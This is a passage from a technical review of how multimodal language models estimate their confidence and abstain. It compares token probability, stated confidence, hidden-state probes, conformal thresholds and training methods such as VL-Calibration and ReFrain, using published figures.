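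Token probability was better than stated confidence on the first five benchmarks but worse on MMMU-Pro. Dang and colleagues attribute its failure there to the difficulty of the questions. That explanation seems incomplete, because difficulty should push an AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.32. InternVL2.5-4B's token probability also still worked on MMStar, where the model's accuracy was only slightly higher than on MMMU-Pro (about 60% and 54%, judging by the study's other figures).

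Some of the disagreement may come from missing scores, which Dang and colleagues recorded as 50 out of 100. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on about 88% of the MMBench questions, but the calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.376. That is roughly the error we would expect if most of its scores were missing and had been recorded as 50.

### Which score suits which answer

In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) report that the best method also depends on the length of the answer. They tested twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

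Several of their methods use more than the model's stated confidence or the probability of the chosen tokens. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the table uses its value at the least certain token in the answer. For self-evaluation, the researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". Kernel language entropy (KLE) measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. The table gives each method's AUROC and the computation it needs, counting one run of the model as 1.

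| Method | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Token entropy, from the original answer | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Token entropy, from a second, more random run | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Self-evaluation | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| KLE | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

For short answers, token entropy from a second run is nearly as good as KLE and takes much less compute. The second run helps because the models generated their original answers with a setting that puts nearly all the probability on one token, which hides their uncertainty. Token entropy works poorly for long answers because their correctness rarely depends on a single word. The result for sentence-length answers is the least certain because it comes from 200 questions in one benchmark.

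Self-evaluation improved with model size, from an average AUROC of 0.66 in the smallest models to 0.75 in the largest, but the confidence scores that models stated remained poor at every size. The researchers could not read a score in 9.6% of responses. Of the rest, 80.7% gave the highest possible confidence, whether or not the answer was right, so maximum scores made up about 73% of all responses. On average, 39% of the answers were wrong. If right and wrong answers received the maximum score equally often, roughly 28% of all responses would be errors with maximum confidence.

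Seifi and colleagues also recalibrated every method on a set of answers marked right or wrong. Every method then had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than giving every answer the same average chance of error. The methods still differed in how well they ranked answers, so a low ECE was not a reason to prefer one method over another.

The researchers concluded that none of the methods ranked answers well enough to be safe for deployment. If users accept errors in 20% of the answers they see, a perfect ranking would let the models answer 78% of the short questions. The best real method, KLE, let them answer 51%.

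### Probes of a model's internal state

A model's internal state may contain information about errors that its stated confidence and token probabilities do not reflect. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal state without changing the model. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, built probes to detect mistakes in reading text from images and videos, such as reading a "50 mph" sign as "60 mph".

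Their most successful probes used hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. The researchers averaged these lists over the words of an answer and trained a separate probe on each layer to predict whether the answer was correct. They then took a vote among the five probes that did best on a validation set. The table shows how often each method either accepted a correct answer or withheld a wrong one.

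| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Agreement among five answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| A VLM trained to judge answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Hidden-state probes | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The probes clearly beat token probability and stated confidence, though on Gemma they were only slightly better than agreement. Some of these figures also look better than they are. For Qwen2.5-VL on the video questions, the probes were right 73.8% of the time, but withholding almost every answer would have been right about 63% of the time.

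On three of the four datasets, the signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the output, so the numbers a user can see may contain less information about errors than earlier layers do. Yao and colleagues suggest that later training disturbs the final layers more than the middle ones.

Probes often worked badly on new kinds of images. Those trained on Qwen2.5-VL's answers about charts, maps and web pages made the right decision 76.3% of the time on that dataset but only 53.7% on the other datasets, where agreement was right 68.0% of the time. Probes trained on the most varied dataset transferred better, at 66.8% compared with 63.1% for agreement.

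Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the signal the probe detects. Hidden states contain much information that may not affect the reply. For example, a probe could predict errors by detecting blur in an image, since blurred text is hard to read, even if the blur does not affect the model's decision to answer.

When prompted to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Qwen2.5-VL still answered essentially every question on all four datasets, even though the probes could often identify its errors.

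### Depending on an image that does not settle the question

If covering part of an image changes a model's confidence, the model is probably using that part, but the image may still not support the answer. Zhang's index of visual sensitivity relies on a related comparison. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) tested whether such changes in confidence show that the image supports the answer. They used InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023, and 2,000 questions, half of them unanswerable.

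Researchers removed the part of each image that mattered most to the question and measured how much InstructBLIP's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they removed a random area of the same size, so the model was using the relevant parts of the images. But the size of the drop did not distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones (AUROC 0.5004).

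The beach photograph shows why this can happen. A model asked which side is winning might answer "the side in red" based on the players. Covering the players would lower its confidence because the answer depends on them, even though the uncovered photograph does not show the score.

The researchers found a suitable area to remove for only 54.7% of the test questions. They recorded no drop for the rest, which could have hidden a weak signal but probably not a strong one. Other signals did little better. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.54, and the AUROC of a more complex probe fell from 0.77 on its training questions to 0.51 on new ones.

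InstructBLIP's confidence was a very poor guide to whether the picture contained enough evidence. This does not contradict the results for text-reading errors, because those probes predicted whether an answer was wrong, not whether the question had an answer. InstructBLIP is an old model, and Kim and colleagues accept that other VLMs may behave differently.

### Does confidence decide whether a model abstains?

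The best evidence that models act on their confidence comes from text-only questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded both token probability and stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain.

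To predict abstention, they fitted a curve to the confidence scores from the first round:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C c+\beta_D d)}}.$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $d$ is a measure of the question's difficulty, and the $\beta$ values are estimated from the data. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 4, $\beta_C$ is −8 and difficulty has no effect. The chance of abstaining is then 88% at a confidence of 0.25, 50% at 0.5 and 12% at 0.75, so the model behaves as if it had a confidence threshold of 0.5. In the real data, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on abstention as the other factors tested, such as the question's topic.

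Such a correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also changed the internal signal directly in one model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its internal state on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and used the difference to push the model towards one state or the other. The model abstained less often when pushed towards high confidence and more often when pushed towards low confidence. This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because the intervention changed the model's behaviour.

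The intervention may not have isolated confidence completely. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the abstention option, so the difference between the groups may also reflect a tendency to abstain. Based on their own analysis, they still attribute most of the effect to a shift in confidence between the options. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis; it abstained on only 4% of questions.

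Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probability, but it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. In this experiment, high stated confidence was therefore a better sign that the model would answer than that its answer was correct.

These findings are compatible with the weak link between confidence and reasoning in VLMs. Kumaran and colleagues studied how confidence affects a model's behaviour, while *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* examines what affects the confidence itself. A model could abstain whenever its confidence was low and still answer unanswerable questions, because poor evidence had not lowered its confidence.

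The text-only result may not carry over fully to images. In thick fog, Qwen3-VL-2B nearly always chose "too unclear", although its internal confidence in a forced answer stayed high. A single threshold on that confidence would not explain why the model abstained in fog but answered in clear conditions. Seifi and colleagues also found that abstentions revealed some errors that the other scores had missed. For short answers, flagging every answer to a question on which the model had abstained in a separate run raised the AUROC of their combined method from 0.76 to 0.81.

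### One set of answers, two sets of counts

When two scores disagree, the same answers fall into different categories. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and an evaluator counts scores above 80% as confident. The counts below are invented, but they follow a common pattern: stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale.

| Category | Stated confidence | Token probability |
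|---|---|---|
| Confident correct answers | 66 | 52 |
| Correct answers below the cut-off | 4 | 18 |
| Overconfident errors | 27 | 9 |
| Hedged errors | 3 | 21 |

With the same model, answers and cut-off, the overconfidence rate is 27% by stated confidence and 9% by token probability. Switching scores changes the category of between 18 and 24 of the 30 errors, depending on how many are confident by both.

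The choice of confidence measure also affects what users see if the system hides unsure answers. With stated confidence, it shows 93 answers, of which 29% are wrong, and with token probability, it shows 61, of which 15% are wrong.

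## Attempts to turn confident errors into abstentions

A method that removes a confident error can replace it with a correct answer, a hedged error or an abstention. It can also turn correct answers into abstentions. In MM-AQA, for example, a verifying agent removed most of one model's errors on the exam questions, but also more than a third of its correct answers. Researchers have tried to remove errors while losing fewer correct answers by setting thresholds on confidence scores, having the model process the image again, and training it differently.

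### A threshold on stated confidence

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tests the simplest method, which is to withhold every answer with a confidence score below a threshold. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. For each question, it received up to 18 frames from the video, chose one of five answers and produced a confidence score from 0 to 1. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

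| Threshold | Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226 | 70 | 4 | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 226 | 66 | 8 | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 173 | 18 | 109 | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 172 | 17 | 111 | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 51 | 1 | 248 | 1.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 withheld 52 errors and 53 correct answers. These were three quarters of the errors and about a quarter of the correct answers, but the two counts are nearly equal because the model was usually right. The higher threshold is worthwhile only if an error does at least slightly more harm than a correct answer does good.

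The threshold also allows only coarse control, because Gemini mostly stated a few round confidence values, such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 withheld only two more answers, while raising it from 0.83 to 0.92 withheld another 137.

When the model was given only six frames, the threshold of 0.71 kept the error rate near 9% by withholding more answers. The paper nevertheless argues that confidence did not follow the evidence, because a two-thirds cut in frames lowered average stated confidence only from 0.832 to 0.804. This criticism seems too harsh. Six frames were evidently enough for most of the questions, since accuracy without a threshold fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%, and a two-thirds fall in confidence would have made the model badly underconfident.

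In a better test from the same paper, the model received only the first or second half of each video, and token probability was the confidence score. With the first half, accuracy fell by 5.1 points but average confidence fell by only one point. With the second half, accuracy fell by 3.7 points and average confidence did not fall. A confidence threshold chosen on full videos would probably let through more errors on these half videos.

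### A threshold with a guarantee

The video study measured its error rates on the same questions it used to compare thresholds, so the 9.4% rate is not guaranteed to hold for new questions. Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with such a guarantee. Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of the claims shown to users to be false, and accepts a 10% chance that the procedure misses this target. The version described here has four steps.

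1. Collect claims like those that the system will meet, and label each one true or false.
2. Fix a list of candidate thresholds without looking at these claims.
3. For each threshold, count the claims that score above it and how many of them are false. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate from these counts.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose upper limit is 5% or less. If there is none, withhold every claim.

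The calculation has to be stricter when there are more candidates, because one of them could pass by luck. If none of the $n$ claims above a threshold is false, the threshold passes when

$$0.95^{\,n} \le \frac{0.10}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of candidates. This takes 45 claims with one candidate, 101 with 17 and 139 with 119.

The guarantee applies to the average error rate among the claims shown, not to any particular claim. It also holds only while new claims come from the same source as the labelled ones, so a system calibrated on clear photographs would have no guarantee on photographs taken in fog.

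### What a 5% limit costs

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, applied this method to claims that an object is in a photograph. They scored each claim by how much the likelihood of its wording under LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped when a black image replaced the photograph. Half of the 1,440 claims were true. To keep errors at or below 5%, the method could assert only 18% of the claims. With a 20% limit, it could assert 40%.

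The filter asserted 18% of the claims partly because half of them were false. A perfect filter would have asserted 50%. At an error rate of 5%, the asserted claims included about 246 of the 720 true ones, so the filter withheld roughly two thirds of the true claims. That loss is heavy, but smaller than the 82% abstention rate suggests.

The 18% is also not guaranteed, because Xu and colleagues measured it on the same claims they used to find the threshold. When they applied the full procedure to 3,000 claims, the guaranteed version asserted 14%.

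### A second look at the image

Xu and colleagues argue that a model should check the image again before it abstains, as a person would when unsure about a small object. Their method takes five enlarged crops of the image and keeps the highest score from the full image or any crop. A small dog, for example, may be easier to recognise in one of the crops.

The crops can also raise the score of a false claim. When Xu and colleagues added the second look but kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits of the data. They restored the guarantee by calibrating the threshold on the scores after the second look. They also restricted the extra crops to claims with borderline scores, which saves computation and gives fewer false claims another chance to pass the threshold.

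| Highest error rate allowed | Claims asserted after one look | Claims asserted with a second look at borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% |

The second look helped at the looser error limits but not at 5%. Xu and colleagues tried seven definitions of "borderline" with 17 thresholds each. Testing these 119 combinations required a stricter calculation, which reduced coverage by more than the crops recovered. With an equally strict calculation, the method without a second look would have asserted only 4% of claims. A less strict version with the second look asserted 32% of claims at the 5% limit, but its error rate exceeded the limit in 21% of the splits.

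The researchers also tested one object from each of LLaVA's own descriptions of 1,563 images. About 21% of these objects were not in the image. At a limit of 10%, the second look raised the share of claims asserted from 24% to 34%. About 79% of the claims were true, so at least 45% of all claims were true but still withheld. At a limit of 5%, neither version could assert any claims.

Replacing the photograph with a black image barely helps to check whether a cup is to the left of a plate, because it makes "left" and "right" less likely by similar amounts. Mirroring the image reverses the correct answer, and comparing the model's scores before and after mirroring raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning images upside down to check "above" and "below" gave an AUROC of 0.50, probably because upside-down scenes are too unlike the model's training images.

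### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A threshold can only withhold wrong answers, while training can also correct them or lower the model's confidence in them. VL-Calibration, a training method by Xiao and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning. The model tries each question eight times, and training makes the attempts that earn higher rewards more likely.

In each attempt, the model describes the picture, reasons about the question and rates its confidence in both parts from 0 to 10. The purpose is to distinguish a misread picture from a mistake in logic. With the two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean,

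$$\Phi = \frac{2vr}{v+r},$$

where $v$ is visual confidence and $r$ is reasoning confidence. This stays close to the lower rating. If $v$ is 0.2 and $r$ is 1, $\Phi$ is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6. The reward for an attempt is then

$$R = a - 2(\Phi - a)^2 - 0.4(v - s)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ estimates how well the picture supports the description.

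Leaving out the last term, a correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.98, a wrong one at 20% loses 0.08 and a wrong one at 90% loses 1.62. The squared penalty is also lowest on average when a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so a model that is right 60% of the time on some type of question does best by stating 60%. Confidence-weighted accuracy, described earlier, would reward it most for stating 100%.

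Nobody labelled the descriptions as accurate or inaccurate, so $s$ is an estimate based on the model's own probabilities. It is high when hiding 80% of the image changes those probabilities a lot and the model has few plausible alternatives for each word. Across 1,500 descriptions, $s$ separated those Gemini 3 Pro judged accurate from those it judged inaccurate with an AUROC of 0.746.

Unlike the penalty rule for guessing, this reward has no separate outcome for abstention, so the model learns to answer every time. Its errors can become abstentions only if someone adds a threshold.

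### Results of VL-Calibration

Xiao and colleagues trained the models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks. The table gives averages and includes the strongest competing method, which is trained similarly but uses a single confidence score.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None added | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
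| Qwen3-VL-4B | Strongest rival | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None added | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Strongest rival | 73.1% | 0.171 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

(The paper's text gives the 8B model's starting ECE as 0.204, but its results for the thirteen benchmarks average 0.401.)

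For the 4B model, the share of wrong answers fell from 48.4% to 27.3%, so a net 21 in every 100 responses changed from wrong to right. Most of this gain probably comes from reinforcement learning in general, because the rival method achieved nearly as much. The separate scores made a larger difference to calibration and ranking, but asking for two scores barely changed ECE until the reward also made visual confidence follow $s$.

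The improvement was uneven. On the university exam questions of MMMU-Pro, the 4B model's ECE was still 0.335 after VL-Calibration, about the same as the competing method's 0.340.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from a set of maths problems. Without the images, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, whereas before training it had fallen only from 0.93 to 0.70. The improvement is large, but the test resembles the training, which rewarded the model for low visual confidence when hiding most of the image made little difference. The result does not show that the model would notice one missing detail. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* found that the trained scores depended little on the model's own reasoning, which is a further reason for doubt.

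### Where the remaining confident errors come from

Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 responses by hand to find out why some errors still had high scores. The most common cause was visual hallucination, in which the model misread something or described a feature that was not in the picture, and then based its answer on that mistake. Other errors came from faulty logic, or from relying on what such pictures usually show instead of the picture itself.

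Better visual perception alone would therefore not remove every overconfident error. The causes are hard to separate, though. For example, answering that a five-legged dog has four legs reflects a prior expectation about dogs, but it is also a wrong description of the picture. The confidence cut-off for a confident error was only 0.40, so the causes might be distributed differently among errors at 0.80 or above.

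The same review covered correct answers with confidence below 0.50. Most involved ambiguous or hard-to-see details, and the rest came from very crowded images or questions too difficult for the model. A confidence threshold would turn these answers into over-abstentions.

### Rewarding a model for recognising ambiguity

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trains models to decline to answer when an image is ambiguous. The abstentions concern safety. In one example, a user asks how to store the unlabelled capsules in a picture, which might be vitamins or something dangerous. The model should say that the picture does not show what they are.

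HumblePRM is a process reward model, a small model that scores the steps of a response separately during training. It checks whether the description of the image is accurate and whether that description justifies the confidence of the answer that follows. A response that correctly notes the missing label and then declares the capsules safe would pass the first check and fail the second. Reddy and colleagues compare HumblePRM with a reward model trained on the same examples that scores only the outcome.

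The test of the trained models used image-prompt pairs that three leading models had all labeled ambiguous. A response counted as correct only if it declined because of the ambiguity, so confident refusals and confident answers were both marked wrong. This rule prevents safety refusals from counting as evidence that a model can detect what it cannot determine from the image.

Reddy and colleagues report that training with HumblePRM considerably increased this kind of abstention in Qwen 3.5 2B and left accuracy on clear images roughly unchanged. The improvement carried over to Gemma 4 E4B. But success with suspicious capsules does not show that a model would abstain when a harmless label is blurred.

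*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Jinyuan Zhang, 2026) describes another use of reinforcement learning, from *To Answer or Not to Answer?* (Jian, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A grader model scores each response against a rubric written for that question, and the score becomes the reward. This could reward justified abstention on ordinary questions, but it requires a rubric for each one. Zhang had no rubrics for the training questions in the experiments below, so those experiments do not compare this method with the others.

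### Counting the correct answers that abstention costs

Zhang's own method, ReFrain, limits how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. The experiments start with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, further trained on 677 answerable multiple-choice records. A probe estimates whether a question is answerable from the model's raw scores for every possible first token of its answer. Zhang then uses separate calibration questions to find the highest threshold at which the model loses no more than a chosen share of its correct answers. When the probe's estimate falls below that threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's answer with "None of the above".

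The test uses 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable records from MM-UPD. Many of these records repeat a question with its options in a different order. "Corrected" in the table means that an answerable record changed from wrong to right.

| Method | Correct abstention | Correct answers lost | Corrected | Accuracy on answerable records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.63% | – | – | 87.22% |
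| ReFrain, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.94% | 0 | 0 | 87.22% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% allowed | 74.05% | 8 | 0 | 87.08% |
| The same probe at its default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 | 81.92% |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.65% | 62 | 41 | 86.85% |
| Ordinary training with abstention examples | 87.47% | 140 | 33 | 85.32% |

With a 0.5% allowance, ReFrain turned 981 wrong answers into correct abstentions and lost 8 correct answers, avoiding over 100 errors for each correct answer lost. Moving to the probe's default threshold added 915 correct abstentions but lost another 290 correct answers, avoiding only about three errors for each additional correct answer lost.

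Almost half of these records are unanswerable, which flatters every method in the table. If only 5% of a user's questions were unanswerable, the default threshold would lose about five correct answers per 100 questions and prevent about two answers to unanswerable ones. The 0.5% setting would lose about 0.14 and prevent about one. (Both settings may also withhold some wrong answers to answerable questions, which would improve the exchange.)

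### Why net accuracy hides losses

Net accuracy is a poor guide to lost answers when a method also corrects errors. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{corrected} - \text{lost}}{\text{answerable records}}.$$

CLIP-UP EmbLoRA trains the model further and adds a signal about how well the image matches the text. It corrected 41 wrong answers but made 62 correct answers wrong, a net loss of 21 out of 5,626, which lowered accuracy by 0.37 percentage points. The 41 corrections would not help someone who relied on one of the 62 answers that became wrong.

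Losses were heavy among the answers the model had just learned. The extra training on answering had corrected the model's answers on 57 records. Of these, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA lost 17, ordinary abstention training lost 34, and ReFrain at the 0.5% setting lost two. The 57 records come from only 28 groups of related images and questions, so these proportions are uncertain.

Counting only losses also favours ReFrain, because it can withhold an answer but never improve one. Corrections benefit users, particularly new ones who don't yet depend on any of the old answers. It seems best to report both losses and corrections.

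### Does the advantage last on new images?

Zhang bounds the chance that a threshold chosen to lose no correct answers in calibration will lose any in a new group of images. The threshold is no higher than the lowest score of any correct answer in the 183 calibration groups, so a new group can lose a correct answer only if that answer scores lower than all of those. If the groups are interchangeable, the chance of this is at most 1/184, or about 0.5%.

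This argument does not apply to images from another source, so Zhang tested the same models and thresholds, unchanged, on 228 new groups of questions about science diagrams. The 0.5% setting raised correct abstention from 21.69% to 66.05% and kept all 836 correct answers. Because records in a group are closely related, the sample is more like 228 independent trials than 836. With 95% confidence, the setting would lose correct answers in at most about 1.3% of similar groups.

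Ordinary abstention training also did well on the diagrams, reaching 70.96%. It lost four correct answers and corrected five wrong ones. ReFrain had a clear advantage in retaining correct answers on the first test, but this shrank to four answers on the diagrams.

Results also depend on the type of unanswerable question. Of MM-UPD's three types, only mismatched images make the question itself unanswerable. In the diagram test, ReFrain at the 0.5% setting abstained on 33.7% of these questions, compared with 42.4% for CLIP-UP EmbLoRA and 49.4% for ordinary abstention training.

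Zhang also replaced ReFrain's probe with other scores while keeping the 0.5% allowance. On the first test, token probability raised correct abstention only from 54.63% to 59.34%. A probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct did no better, at 58.23%, despite an AUROC of 0.904 for that task, so predicting wrong answers is evidently a different task from detecting unanswerable questions.

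### The interventions compared

| Intervention | Change in errors | Change in abstention | Correct answers lost | Test on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video threshold of 0.71 | Wrong answers shown fell from 70 to 18 | Withheld answers rose from 4 to 109 | 53 of 226 | Same questions with fewer frames; error stayed near 9% |
| Guaranteed 5% limit, one look | At most 5% of asserted claims false | 86% of claims withheld | About two thirds of true claims in the related test without a guarantee | Repeated random splits of one dataset |
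| Second look at a 10% limit | At most 10% of asserted claims false | Withheld claims fell from 77% to 68% | Fewer than with one look | Also tested on the model's own descriptions |
| VL-Calibration, 4B model | Wrong answers fell from 48.4% to 27.3% | No abstention | Only net accuracy reported, which rose | Mostly benchmarks from other sources; uneven calibration |
| HumblePRM | Fewer confident verdicts on ambiguous images | Considerably more on ambiguous images | Accuracy on clear images roughly unchanged | Separately built benchmark and a second model |
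| ReFrain, 0.5% allowed | Answers to unanswerable records fell from 2,292 to 1,311 | Correct abstention rose from 54.63% to 74.05% | 8 of 4,907 | 228 new groups; no losses |
| Ordinary abstention training | Answers to unanswerable records fell from 2,292 to 633 | Correct abstention rose from 54.63% to 87.47% | 140 of 4,907, with 33 corrected | 228 new groups; 4 lost and 5 corrected |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the tasks and starting models differ. ReFrain's low losses were measured on multiple-choice questions on which the starting model was already 87% accurate, while the 5% limit applies to an older model judging claims, many of which were false. The figures for ReFrain and ordinary abstention training also do not show how many of the prevented errors were overconfident, because Zhang counted answers to unanswerable questions regardless of confidence.
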